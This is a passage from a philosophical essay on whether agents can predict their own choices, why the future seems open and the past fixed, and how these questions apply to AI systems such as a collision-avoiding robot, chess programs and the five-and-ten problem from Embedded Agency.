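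Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, accept that deliberation produces gaps of this kind, but they don't think the gaps are a problem. (The title plays on "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", Hájek's name for Levi's view. A credence is a degree of belief.) Their example is a detective called Marple who is 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something important, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reports that afternoon that she *is* 75 per cent confident has missed the point, because she is revising her opinion and hasn't yet settled on a new one. Her opinion about whether the butler will strike again is also suspended. Liu and Price see nothing odd in deliberation suspending the diner's beliefs about her order, since thinking about evidence can suspend Marple's beliefs for an afternoon.

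This answers the complaint about gaps, but it doesn't show that deliberation has to produce them. Marple could keep her old figure as a rough guide until she had finished. Her gap comes from the time she takes to think, and a faster thinker would have a shorter one.

Liu and Price therefore add a reason that doesn't depend on speed, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, not by examining your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to what the belief is about. Moran thinks "What am I going to do?" works the same way. You normally answer it by considering the reasons for each course of action. You learn what you will do by deciding, whereas other people have to learn it from evidence.

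Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks him whether he wants toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast, and his forecasts keep turning out wrong. After a week she sarcastically asks whether he wants toast and whether he expects to order toast *today*. Once he is deciding about today's toast, the second question seems to leave him nothing more to answer, because asking for a forecast amounts to asking him to decide again.

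But a phone in the guest's pocket might use a record of his breakfasts to forecast his order while he hesitates. Liu and Price reply that the phone isn't part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision. They concede that people who count the guest and the phone as one extended agent will reach a different conclusion, and they think much of the dispute is about what "agent" and "credence" mean.

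Their concession goes further than they suggest, because the guest can remember without the phone that he ordered toast on one morning out of seven. Moran's point explains why remembering this isn't the same as deciding about the toast, and why the guest normally thinks about whether he is hungry instead, but not why he would have to forget his record or draw no conclusion from it.

### Epistemic freedom

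Joyce holds almost the opposite view to Levi's. He thinks people who are deliberating can have beliefs about what they will do, and need them. Their confidence that they will choose an option rises and falls as the option looks better or worse to them, and they have decided once they are certain. Adjusting an ordinary belief this way would be wishful thinking, but Joyce thinks it is acceptable here because beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true.

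He takes this idea from the philosopher David Velleman, who in 1989 called it epistemic freedom. Someone has epistemic freedom about a claim if she knows that believing it would make it true and believing the opposite would make it false. According to Velleman, she may believe either one, whatever evidence she already has, because adopting the belief will give her evidence for it. If the diner becomes sure that she will have the soup, her certainty is good evidence that she will. In 2007 Joyce concluded that someone who is still deliberating can "legitimately ignore any evidence" about what she is likely to do.

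In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes objects that such a belief has nothing to support it until the person has formed it. This objection also applies to the freedom Velleman describes. The diner can foresee that either belief would be well supported once she held it, but this gives her no evidence for one rather than the other.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make a related point using a coin with "The result is Heads" printed on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but we can still have evidence beforehand about which it will be, for instance if the coin is biased. So we aren't entitled to ignore earlier evidence about a statement just because the statement makes itself true. Unlike the coin, the diner can settle the matter by asking herself which dish she would prefer. This supports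 treating her decision as an act rather than a belief, as Ismael's comparison with promises suggests.

In the same paper, Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so forming the intention is already a kind of prediction. Levi uses "prediction" only for opinions based on evidence. Both think the diner doesn't reach her decision by weighing evidence about herself. Ismael's usage is closer to Joyce's. In 2012 she argued, against Wittgenstein, that people do *know* their own intentions, although this knowledge is "degenerate because self-fulfilling".

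The diagnosis is convincing for Joyce and Levi, but it doesn't refute Hájek, who is talking about ordinary probabilities based on evidence such as past choices. He thinks the diner can have these while she deliberates. Katia Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, accepts many of his criticisms but says he never considers the most plausible version of the view he attacks. She describes the view as one about whether it is rational for people to take predictions of their choice into account while they make it, which is a different question from whether they can have the predictions at all.

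### What a forecast of oneself is good for

Suppose you are wondering whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably decide to stay in bed. White asks how this judgment could count for or against staying there. If you treated it as a reason to get up and were persuaded, you would no longer have grounds for thinking you would probably stay in bed, and your reason would disappear. If you treated it as a reason to stay in bed, you would be forgetting that you can overturn the prediction by getting up. White accepts this much of Spohn and Levi's case.

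He stresses, however, that it covers only the choice someone is making now. In one of his examples, you would like to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but your calls usually end with you saying something cruel. You could ring her and be kind, but if you probably won't be kind, it may be better not to ring. Here you are using a prediction about what you will choose to say later to decide whether to ring now. Levi allows this too, and Ramsey noticed in 1929 that people can ask of a future effort, "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

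White adds a limit with the example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and has just learned one from a friend. Pierre expects to give it away sooner or later, so he decides to tell it now, while it will impress a popular crowd. White objects that Pierre is using his own expected disloyalty to gain something that a loyal friend would have to give up. It would be different if Pierre told the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm.

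In *Prediction and Decision*, a 2026 paper on the Aristotelian Society's website, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues against the idea, rooted in Kant, that people predict from one standpoint and decide from another, and can't properly combine the two. She thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to people like Pierre, who expect to do something they shouldn't. Her own examples are of people who expect to do what they have good reason to do.

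In one example, your best friend is certain that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgement, so you are certain too. But you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to see them, and you haven't decided. Over the following weeks the reasons become clearer to you, and you decide. Hieronymi sees no point at which you would have to suspend your confidence in the forecast. If anything, your deliberation keeps confirming how well your friend knows you.

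Hieronymi argues that you can be certain of what you will do and still regard it as open, provided that "open" means that it depends on your decision. She distinguishes what is certain from what is impervious to your decisions. Your eventual death is both, so it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to die someday. A genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal may be uncertain and still impervious, if nothing you do affects the odds. The adoption is certain but not impervious, because it will happen only if you decide on it.

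This seems right, and it counts against Levi's claim that nobody can be certain of a choice while making it. It also fits White's point about staying in bed. Your friend's forecast makes you certain, but it isn't what makes adopting the child a good idea. Predictions about later choices can give people reasons, whether they expect to fail or to succeed. Someone may decide to become a whistle-blower partly because she is sure her resolve will hold.

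### A forecaster in the same head

Ismael can accept Hieronymi's examples. She holds, as in the case of the exercise plans, that predictions depend on decisions and don't constrain them. She also grants that people can correctly forecast their own choices by choosing what they forecast, and she thinks this is compatible with an open future.

She still thinks prediction stops at one point, which she illustrates with a chess program playing White. The program can work out how a game between two other programs will go, even if one is an exact copy of itself. When it tries to work out its own game, it soon reaches its own first move, which depends on a decision it hasn't made. As with the diner's decision, any answer it gave would make itself true, so it can't calculate further until it decides. It could run a copy of itself and play whatever the copy chose, but running the copy would then be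 its way of deciding.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that no finite machine can predict itself in complete detail. It would need to contain a model of itself, but adding the model would enlarge the machine, so the model would have to be extended to cover the addition, and so on without end. They point out that people nevertheless make good rough predictions of their own decisions all the time. They argue that this is possible because one process in a person's head can predict another, as long as the prediction doesn't affect the process it is about.

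Braddon-Mitchell and Miller give the example of Pippa, an academic in Michigan who is considering a job in Hong Kong. She gathers a lot of information about both jobs and compares them carefully. Her friend Janet wonders why she bothers, since there is no way she will go. During a tea break Pippa thinks the same, for the same reasons, because she knows what she is like. She then resumes her comparison and eventually decides to stay in Michigan. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that one part of her mind was deliberating while another part guessed the result. Pippa as a whole could therefore predict her decision, even though the deliberating part couldn't predict itself. If minds are generally divided like this, they doubt that Ismael has explained why the future seems open to people.

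Ismael agrees that processes that bypass deliberation might predict its result, "if the predictions are kept from decision processes". She argues that this does not make the future less open, because people can act on any forecast that does reach them.

This answer works for a forecast hidden in a part of the brain that has no influence on deliberation. It doesn't quite fit Pippa, who is aware of the forecast while she drinks her tea. Her forecast comes true because it contains no information about the two jobs and she wouldn't move to Hong Kong just to prove herself wrong. A forecast needs to be hidden only from someone who would act against it or whose decision it would otherwise change.

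So the claim that people can't predict their own choices while making them is too strong. They can assign probabilities to their options, and sometimes they can be certain which one they will choose. But a forecast can't replace a decision. If Pippa had written to Hong Kong to turn down the job on the grounds that she was going to turn it down anyway, she would still have been making the decision, but for a bad reason.

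Ismael's case for the open future is therefore stronger if it rests on how events depend on decisions rather than on any inability to foresee them. Pippa was almost certain that she would stay in Michigan, but she could still have taken the job in Hong Kong if her comparison had clearly favoured it, in which case she and Janet would both have been wrong.

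## Why the future is open to an agent and the past is not

Pippa's decision affects where she lives next year but not where she went to school. This isn't explained by the fact that she is part of the world she is thinking about, since she was equally part of it when she was at school. Ismael accepts that her own point about self-reference is "entirely time-symmetric". The philosopher Christoph Hoerl (2023), in *The Flow of time*, adds that interference doesn't distinguish past from future either, unless we simply assume that decisions affect only what comes later.

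Ismael traces the difference between past and future to the thermodynamic gradient, the rise of entropy from a low-entropy past, which fills the present with records of the past. Newton's laws don't explain the difference, because they work equally well in both directions of time.

### Albert's three ingredients

Ismael bases her account of the gradient on *Time and Chance* (2000), by the philosopher of physics David Albert. Albert describes a physical system in two ways. Its microstate specifies the position and momentum of every particle, while its macrostate specifies only large-scale features, such as temperature and shape. A vast number of microstates fit any one macrostate, and entropy measures how many.

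Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, and we note only how many are in each half. There is one way for all of them to be on the left, but about 10²⁹ ways for them to be split evenly. If every arrangement is equally likely, each half will contain between 40 and 60 molecules about 96 per cent of the time. A real box holds so many molecules that we never see a noticeably uneven split unless someone has just arranged one.

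Positions and momenta vary continuously, so physicists measure a volume of microstates instead of counting them. The entropy of a macrostate is

*S* = *k* log *W*

where *W* is the volume of all the microstates that fit the macrostate and *k* is a constant.

Albert's first ingredient is the dynamical laws, which determine how each microstate changes. His second is a rule about probability, which he calls the Statistical Postulate. If all we know about a system is its macrostate *M*, then the probability that its microstate lies in some region *R* of *M* is

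P(*R* | *M*) = volume of *R* / volume of *M*

We can make good predictions with these two ingredients. For example, nearly all the microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to cool water with no ice, so we should expect the ice to melt.

But the first two ingredients alone lead to the wrong conclusion about the past. Because the laws work in both directions, nearly all the same microstates also came from a glass of cool water with no ice. We would have to conclude that the cube probably formed by itself half an hour ago and has just started to melt, whereas everyone believes that it used to be bigger.

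To correct this, Albert adds a third ingredient, the Past Hypothesis, which is that entropy was extremely low when the universe was young. Most histories in which ice cubes and footprints form by chance out of disorder don't fit such a beginning. Among the histories that do, the Statistical Postulate gives nearly all the probability to those in which entropy has been rising ever since.

Not everyone accepts the Past Hypothesis in this form. The philosopher John Earman called it "not even false" in the title of a 2006 paper, and others would rather apply the account to small, isolated systems than to the whole universe. Ismael thinks her argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled, because any adequate theory has to explain why the present contains so much information about the past.

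### How the present fills with records

A footprint is evidence of a walker only if the sand was smooth beforehand. If sand were just as likely to start out covered in foot-shaped hollows, we could infer nothing from a hollow. The Past Hypothesis supports the assumption that things were more orderly before the event that marked them. Ismael notes that laboratory measurements depend on the same assumption, because a pointer reading is informative only if we can assume how the instrument was set before it interacted with the sample.

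Some questions about the past are easy to answer when the matching questions about the future are very hard. Tracks in the snow show which way the last skier went, and bones in the ground show that an animal died there. But nobody can tell from the snow which way the next skier will go, or from the ground that an animal will die there in the next ten years.

Rovelli points out that a low-entropy past doesn't guarantee records. Records also require many systems that are nearly isolated from one another and slow to reach equilibrium, the state in which nothing changes on a large scale. A footprint in damp sand can last until the tide comes in, but the mark left by a foot dipped in the sea disappears within seconds.

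The gradient also helps to explain why some creatures use records. An animal that can read the signs of predators and prey has an advantage, and a greater one if it can plan around what it has learned. Rovelli thinks this evolutionary story is more important than Ismael's brief mention of it suggests. Her agents want to influence the future, and a critic could ask why they would want to unless the future were already open. Rovelli answers that natural selection can explain why organisms have purposes without assuming an open future. The explanation assumes only that the world has a direction in time, which the gradient supplies.

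### Comparing two walks on a beach

Ismael argues that the same gradient that gives people records of the past also lets them affect the future. A footprint, for example, is either a record of a walk or an effect of it, depending on whether someone looks back from the footprint or forward from the walk. She therefore calls the practical arrow, the sense that people can affect the future but not the past, "just the flip side of the epistemic arrow".

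"The Open Universe" gives only the forward half of the calculation behind this. Ismael adds the other half in her reply to the commentaries. Suppose a woman is standing at the edge of a beach at noon, deciding whether to walk across it or go home. The sand is smooth except for a line of paw prints. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take everything about the present that someone could observe, and spread probability over all the microstates that fit it.
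2. Add the supposition that she decides to walk. Run the probabilities forward with the laws to see what to expect.
3. Run them backward too, this time keeping only histories that fit the Past Hypothesis.
4. Do the same again, supposing that she decides to go home, and compare the results.

Nobody could carry out this calculation for a real beach, but with invented numbers the result might look like this:

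| Event | If she walks | If she goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Her footprints are on the sand at ten past twelve | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A dog crossed the beach this morning | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Her decision at noon to walk or go home affects whether her footprints are on the beach at ten past twelve, but it doesn't affect the paw prints the dog has already left. Those paw prints screen off what the dog did from her decision, meaning that once we take them into account, her walking or going home gives us no further information about the dog. Nothing on the beach at noon screens off her later footprints from her decision, because the present contains no comparable records of the future.

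Ismael says it is enough that some trace exists, "no matter how insignificant", so the woman doesn't need to have noticed the paw prints. The procedure also doesn't assume that causes come before their effects. It uses only probabilities, and Ismael thinks this makes it less vulnerable than Albert's account, which relies on claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Critics of that account have constructed cases in which it seems that a past event would have been different if someone had acted differently in the present.

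The table covers only events large enough for people to observe. If Hoefer is right that a different choice would require a slightly different microscopic past, the positions of some molecules this morning vary with whether the woman walks. Ismael leaves open whether records are a complete barrier to influence on the past or only an "approximate and emergent" one. In a deterministic classical world, the barrier seems more likely to be approximate. But the woman couldn't make use of the molecular differences, because she can't tell which molecules would have been where.

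### Acting for the sake of the past

Records can't screen off a past event that has left none. Suppose a customer in a Berlin bakery has forgotten where she grew up, and no documents or witnesses survive. Half of the customers like her grew up in the city. Of these, 60 per cent choose a certain doughnut, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The probabilities are then:

P(Berlin childhood | chooses the doughnut) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

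P(Berlin childhood | chooses something else) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33

Her childhood now varies with her choice, just as the footprints did, but it would be absurd for her to choose the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin.

Price finds Ismael persuasive about why people can affect the future, but he uses his doughnut example to argue that she hasn't explained why they can't affect the past in the same way. The physical connections between present and past make each evidence about the other, so something else has to explain why we can use those connections in only one direction.

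Price draws on Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that it seems a fundamental fact that the future is due to the present and the past is not. Ramsey thought that if we try to make this clear, "it turns into nonsense or a definition". He concluded that this asymmetry reflects the situation of someone deliberating. She traces the consequences of her possible actions and treats her present action as the "only ultimate contingency", the one thing that everything else may depend on and that she doesn't try to infer.

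Michael Dummett took up the question in 1964 in "Bringing About the Past". He imagined intelligent trees that can talk to one another and observe the world but can't act. They watch a world in which a young apple tree shrinks to a pip, and an apple forms around the pip from material in the soil. The apple starts to roll, gathers speed, bounces, then leaps up and attaches to a branch. The trees couldn't explain from earlier conditions why the apple began to roll at that moment, so they would do better to explain earlier events by later ones. Dummett thought that even observers who never act could therefore notice that explanation has a direction, but that the full idea of a cause comes from doing one thing so that another will happen.

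Price thinks the missing factor is the direction in which the agent deliberates. To test whether a Berlin childhood causes a craving for doughnuts, he imagines someone choosing to raise a child in Berlin. The craving still tends to follow, so the childhood is a cause. To test the reverse, he imagines someone producing the craving directly in an adult. The decision to do so comes just before the craving and replaces whatever would normally have led to it. If a coin toss decides which adults get the craving, those who get it are no more likely to have grown up in Berlin than those who don't. The decision breaks the connection with childhood because people deliberate before they act, not after.

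Since the direction of the future depends on the agent, Price thinks we can imagine it differing from the direction in which entropy increases. His example is people who intervene in a virtual world where entropy falls as their own time passes. To them, "the future" of that world would still be the direction in which they deliberate.

Ismael says she has no firm view about what "the future" means and isn't sure how much depends on it. She resists treating the agent as something added to the world from outside, with its own direction in time. Agents are physical systems that use up energy, and they evolved to take advantage of records. Both facts tie their direction to the thermodynamic gradient. She considers the connection between the agent's direction and the thermodynamic one "physical not conceptual", with an explanation that starts with the Past Hypothesis and ends with the agent's point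 of view.

On reflection, Ismael sees why Price separates them. He wants to discourage people from projecting their own direction onto the world, and to leave room for interpretations of quantum mechanics in which influence also runs backward in time. She agrees with both aims.

I think Price is right about the bakery. Comparing probabilities doesn't distinguish a symptom from an effect, and the customer has to treat her choice as an intervention that breaks its usual link with her upbringing. Ismael's account of decisions already allows this, so she can accept his point with little change to it. Price accepts that the gradient explains why actual agents face the direction in time that they do. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about where the explanation should begin.

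### A machine that learns by acting

Ismael's reply relies on a design for a simple physical agent from Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn's *Stepping down from mere appearance* (2023). The agent is a machine that runs on heat flowing from something hot to something cold, as a steam engine does. It has actuators that push on the world, sensors that the world pushes on, and a learning machine that connects the two.

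When an actuator moves, it does work on the surroundings and on the learning machine, which then simulates what the sensors should register. The agent compares this simulated sensation with the real one. If they don't match, it adjusts the learning machine's settings before it acts again. Errors waste energy, so as the machine learns to predict better, it gives off less heat. Learning also lowers the machine's entropy, which is possible because the agent as a whole dissipates energy into its surroundings.

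The machine can learn only if it keeps track of which sensation went with which action, so it has to label each sensor record with its action. Shrapnel and colleagues argue that this labelling puts the sensations in order in time, so that the actuator serves as a clock. The machine doesn't need a separate clock, and could learn just as well if it acted at random intervals.

The result is a model of what the machine can bring about by acting. It is one-sided because it contains only relationships the machine can exploit. A machine that never used its actuators might still find patterns in what it sensed, but it would have great difficulty working out which were causal. For example, a correlation between bad breath and cancer doesn't show whether one causes the other.

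This gives Price's missing ingredient a physical basis. The machine can act, receive a sensation and then correct itself, in that order, only while heat flows from hot to cold, so the direction of its activity comes from the physics. But the paper explains how the machine learns and contains little about how it selects one action over another, so it models only part of what a self-governing system does.

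Shrapnel and colleagues also conclude, more radically, that there can be, in Ismael's words, "no pure and complete conception" of the world independent of our own activity. The machine doesn't establish this. Its model is centred on its own actions, but that doesn't prevent someone else from describing the same world without putting those actions at the centre.

### Whether the instability is in the world

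Zijian Zhu objects to Ismael's inference from unstable beliefs to an unstable future. In the passages Ismael quotes, he asks why he can't hold different views at different times about the same fixed reality.

Comparing acts shows how Ismael's detective, who changes her mind about the culprit, differs from the patient who wavers all night over a risky operation. Suppose the detective accuses the butler, and then suppose instead that she accuses the husband. The butler is equally likely to be guilty in both cases, because fingerprints, bloodstains and other traces of the crime screen off the killer's identity from what she now says. Her changes of mind therefore reflect only ignorance. The patient's case involves interference, because the probability that a surgeon operates on her next week is high if she agrees to the operation and close to zero if she refuses.

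Ismael replies that Zhu assumes a clean separation between representations and the world, even though the patient's thoughts move her hand when she signs the consent form.

Ismael is right that what happens later depends on what the agent decides, but Zhu has a point about the word "instability". Suppose a patient leans towards an operation at two in the morning, leans against it at three, and decides at breakfast to have it next week. Her expectations change twice during the night, but the events of next week don't change with them, because there is only one next week, and what happens in it depends on her final decision. Ismael says that the future itself "hangs in the balance", but she has supported this only in the sense that later events depend on a mind that wavers.

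She replies that "fixed" has no further meaning that could be used against her. If someone insists that next week is fixed because whatever will happen will happen, they have said only that everything that happens happens. This is a good answer to a fatalist, but a determinist can make the more definite claim that the laws and the complete state of the universe last month entail the operation. That claim has content, even though it is compatible with the operation depending on her decision.

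Zhu's second objection is that people lose traces of the past as well as discover new ones. If records keep the past fixed, the past might become less fixed whenever a trace is lost, for example when the tide washes one away.

Ismael answers that Zhu's idea of an available record is too narrow. A record is available if some physically possible measurement could extract the information from the present state of the world, even if no one has collected it or has the technology to read it yet. Geologists can date rocks from the radioactive atoms in them, and telescopes can pick up radiation left over from the early universe. Both kinds of information existed long before anyone knew how to use them.

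This reply works only if records, in Ismael's sense, amount to less than the complete microstate. If every microscopic detail of the present counted as a record, the records would together fix the woman's decision on the beach as well, leaving no alternatives to compare. Some past events may therefore have left no records in this sense.

Losing the last record of an event stops people from finding out about it, but it doesn't give them a way to bring it about by acting now. The customer in the bakery has no records of her childhood, and she still can't choose where it took place. Price's point about intervention explains this better than Ismael's point about records does.

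### How much of the experience of time this explains

Natalja Deng, who reviewed Ismael's book with Landsman, is more sympathetic to the paper. In her commentary, as Ismael quotes and summarises it, Deng argues that Ismael is trying to find what underlies the dispute between the A-theory and the B-theory over whether time really passes. Each theory turns something useful into a complete account of time. Physicists need the relations between events that are the same from every point of view, while people making decisions need the series of views they have from one moment to the next. Deng thinks Ismael keeps both and gives up the theories, so that the B-theory becomes "a sort of intellectual mirage".

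Ismael calls this reading deeply insightful, but it is less clear that she has moved past the dispute. In *On moving past the ABCs*, Deng finds the philosopher Craig Callender's book *What Makes Time Special* ambiguous between rejecting the debate and taking a side in it, and a similar question arises for Ismael's work. She tells Hoerl that nothing changes in an absolute sense and that only the agent's perspective differs from one time to another, which a B-theorist could accept. For example, her breakfast on 1 January 2026 is open when she looks forward to it and fixed when she looks back.

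Deng also asks what has become of the "relentless" forward movement that Penrose described, and why it should still count as an arrow. Ismael admits that she can't give a very precise answer. In her view, the ordinary sense of an open future is vague and easier to express in images than to analyze, so explaining it is partly interpretation.

Hoerl doubts that Ismael has captured the idea of things coming into being. Ismael warns readers not to take her account in a "too thinly epistemic way", and Hoerl thinks the words "too thinly" are revealing. An agent who can't in principle predict the future is in a different position from one who merely happens not to know it, but both descriptions are still about what the agent can know. Hoerl suggests starting from the simpler idea that people must be able to bring things into existence to act at all. This requires a time when a thing doesn't exist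 yet and a later time when it exists because of them.

Hoerl also questions Ismael's claim that agents choose their actions "with an eye to the records they will leave". One of his examples is someone planning the perfect crime, who wants to leave no records. Ismael could reply that she uses "record" for any later sign of the act, including the jewels in the thief's pocket. Hoerl's other example is harder for her to answer. He quotes John Dryden's version of a poem by Horace, in which a happy man tells tomorrow to do its worst because he has lived today. The man cares that the day happened, whether or not it left a trace.

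This seems right about why people value what they have done. But Hoerl's starting point supports only dependence. In a four-dimensional universe, bringing a house into existence means that there is a house at later times because someone built it. If he means more than this, he needs a universe in which reality grows or changes, and people building houses doesn't show that we live in one. Hoerl thinks nobody can prove this either way, because we can't step outside our position as agents to check.

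The Past Hypothesis implies that the present contains many more records of the past than anything similar for the future. This is a difference of degree, and there could be creatures that seemed to remember both the past and the future but remembered the past much better. To people, though, the two seem different in kind. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller therefore conclude that interference and records may be part of the explanation, but that psychologists and neuroscientists still have most of the work to do.

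Ismael agrees that interference is only part of the explanation. In her support, one can add that the past and future differ more sharply for action than for knowledge. People know a fair amount about the future and have forgotten most of the past, but nothing they do noticeably affects the past. That is close to a difference in kind, and it may be why Penrose thought the feeling of being able to affect the future mattered more than the difficulty of guessing it.

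The experience of time that needs explaining may differ from person to person. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller cite research in which non-philosophers differed considerably over whether time seemed to pass. They suggest testing whether people who can observe their own deliberation from a distance, as Pippa did over her tea, also experience time differently. Ismael welcomes the suggestion.

### Dependence without indeterminacy

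Philosophers often mean something stronger by an open future than Ismael does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes the intuitive idea that the past is settled and determinate while the future appears to be neither. This raises the question of whether statements about unsettled parts of the future are true or false at all. *Back to the Open Future* (Barnes and Cameron 2011) defends the view that it is metaphysically indeterminate how things will turn out. On this view, whether the woman will walk across the beach is unsettled in the world itself, not only in our knowledge of it.

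Ismael's argument doesn't show that the future is open in this sense. She assumes deterministic laws and a four-dimensional universe, and says that "what is true is what is true". Her point about relativity concerns what lies in the agent's own past, and doesn't make any event indeterminate. Whether people ordinarily have the weaker sense in mind is a separate question. Hodroj, Latham and Miller (2023), in *Our Naïve Representation of Time and of the Open Future*, note that philosophers have modelled openness in several ways.

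Some of Ismael's conclusions seem to go further, such as her claim that there is "no mind-independent world insofar as the world includes minds". Taking away everyone's thoughts would also mean taking away the bridges and cities they helped to build, but a description of the universe that included both could still be complete. Rovelli accepts that if we describe a process from outside and in full microscopic detail, its future is no more open than its past. He agrees with Ismael that whoever described the whole universe this way would also be a physical thing, and would have left itself out. This limits what anyone can know about the whole universe without making the universe itself incomplete.

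The argument establishes that the future depends on the agent's choice, and explains why the dependence runs in that direction, but it doesn't establish any further kind of openness. This dependence is still more than ignorance about what the agent will choose. Even if the woman's brother, watching from a window, knows her well enough to be sure that she will go home, the sand will stay smooth because she goes home, and it would have had footprints in it if she had walked.

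## AI systems that represent themselves when they choose

A robot could take the woman's place on the beach. If it compared crossing the sand with turning back and acted on the result, its comparison would determine whether there were tracks on the sand ten minutes later. Ismael thinks the features of mental life she relies on belong to "any designed artifact or naturally evolved system" that uses information to guide its behaviour. Her account should therefore apply to AI systems, and people who design them have faced some of the same problems.

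### A machine that answers and a machine that moves

Ismael presents self-reference as a practical difficulty for anyone programming an artificial general intelligence. Her example is the question-answering computer that can't truthfully answer whether its next answer will be "no". For a machine that only stores knowledge, she considers this a glitch that designers will want to suppress. They could, for instance, let it leave the screen blank. The true answer would then be "no", and the machine could store that answer as long as it never displayed it.

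Rovelli sees even less of a problem. Telling a computer to answer this question truthfully amounts to telling it to print "no" if it prints "yes" and "yes" if it prints "no". He thinks one can dismiss such instructions as self-contradictory. In his view, the future would look open even without any paradox, because knowledge affects action.

A machine that has to act can't easily leave itself out of its predictions. In a note to her 2019 paper, Ismael imagines a robot with sensors that has to move among other moving objects without colliding with them. To predict whether an approaching object will hit it, the robot has to predict its own movements, which depend on its choices.

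Suppose a trolley is rolling towards the robot. The chance of a collision is 0.9 if the robot stays put, 0.1 if it steps left and 0.3 if it steps right. An engineer who expects it to stay put half the time, and to go left or right a quarter of the time each, should calculate:

P(collision) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.55

This figure doesn't help the robot decide what to do. Ismael says that if the robot wants to avoid a collision, it should make the choice that gives the lowest probability of one. So it should step left, and then expect a collision with probability 0.1.

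If its designers had rewarded the robot only for accurate predictions, it would have no reason to move. It would be right 90 per cent of the time whether it stayed put and predicted a collision or stepped left and predicted that nothing would hit it. Ismael doesn't discuss this version of the robot, but it shows why agency in her thick sense needs goals as well as interference.

### The chess program's next move

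Rovelli gives the example of a strictly deterministic chess computer that explores many ways the game could continue before each move. He says that its future is "in a very literal sense, open", because its representation of the game contains all these continuations. He adds that the exploring is itself a physical process that helps determine which continuation happens. The openness has to come from this causal role, because a program that analyses a game from last year also represents many continuations, including some in which the loser wins, though nothing about that game is still open.

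Ismael agrees with Rovelli. In her version, the program's forecast of its own game stops at its next move. Even after deciding on that move, it can't work out the rest, because the move after that depends on its opponent's reply. She concludes that the game "plays out in steps that I can't compress".

That claim is too strong for some positions. If the program can give a series of checks that each leave its opponent only one legal reply, it can work out the rest of the game before it makes a move. But it does so by choosing all its moves at once, so it still has no forecast of its next move until it has selected one, and Ismael's main claim still holds.

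An ordinary chess program also has no way to take in a forecast. Someone could run a copy of it on a faster computer, announce each move in advance and be right every time. The example therefore supports the claim that, for this program, forecasting its move and choosing it are the same calculation, which is close to Lloyd's explanation of why people can't foresee their decisions. It doesn't illustrate Ismael's other claim, that an agent can act against any forecast it hears, because that would require a machine that can take in forecasts about itself.

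### Five dollars or ten

Ismael refers readers interested in how these issues arise in building AI to two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of advanced AI. The paper on realistic world-models is about how a machine can learn about a world that contains it, and how its designers can define its goals in terms of that world. The paper on self-reference covers how a machine could trust an improved version of itself, given that a mathematical system generally can't prove its own reliability.

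*Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes two problems for a machine that has to model a world it is part of. Standard theories of rational learning start with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rule out those that conflict with what the learner observes. A machine inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store even one complete hypothesis. Its beliefs may also change what it is trying to describe. The posts compare this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route.

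The posts also describe the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that knows its own program makes an absurd choice. The agent wants as much money as possible and may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill from a table. Let *A* be the amount it takes and *U* the amount it ends up with, so that *U* = *A*. The agent decides by looking for mathematical proofs about what follows from each action. If it finds a proof that taking five yields more than taking ten, it takes five. If it has found no such proof after a very long search, it takes ten.

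Consider this statement, *P*:

If *A* = 5, then *U* = 5, and if *A* = 10, then *U* = 0.

It looks plainly false, but the agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of *P*.
2. Then the agent will find it and, because of how it decides, take five.
3. In that case *A* = 5 and *U* = 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. It is then false that *A* = 10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
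5. So if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true.

This doesn't yet prove *P*. But according to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. So if the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of *P* and takes the five dollars.

Logicians call the second half of *P* vacuously true, since it is true only because the agent doesn't take ten. "If the agent takes ten, it ends up with a million dollars" is true for the same reason. *Embedded Agency* calls the argument a spurious proof and points out that more thinking won't help, because the proof is correct.

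Ismael doesn't discuss this problem, but it bears on her account. She argues that a belief about what one is deciding can't be false, because it makes itself true. The agent's belief that it will take the five is true in this way, and so is everything else it has proved, yet it gets five dollars less than it could have. Nor can she reply that preference settles the answer where truth no longer constrains it. The agent sensibly prefers more money to less, but it lacks a sensible estimate of what taking the other bill would bring.

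### What a free variable repairs

The agent could do what Ismael recommends and treat its action as a free variable. It would then ignore everything it can prove about which bill it will take, and keep only the fact that *U* = *A*. Setting *A* to 5 makes *U* 5 and setting it to 10 makes *U* 10, so the agent would take the ten. Setting *A* in this way is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because it cuts the link between the agent's program and its action.

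But Ismael also tells agents to work out what to expect by conditioning on what they decide, and that can go wrong for actions they never take. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, then

P(*U* = 10 | *A* = 10) = P(*U* = 10 and *A* = 10) / P(*A* = 10) = 0/0

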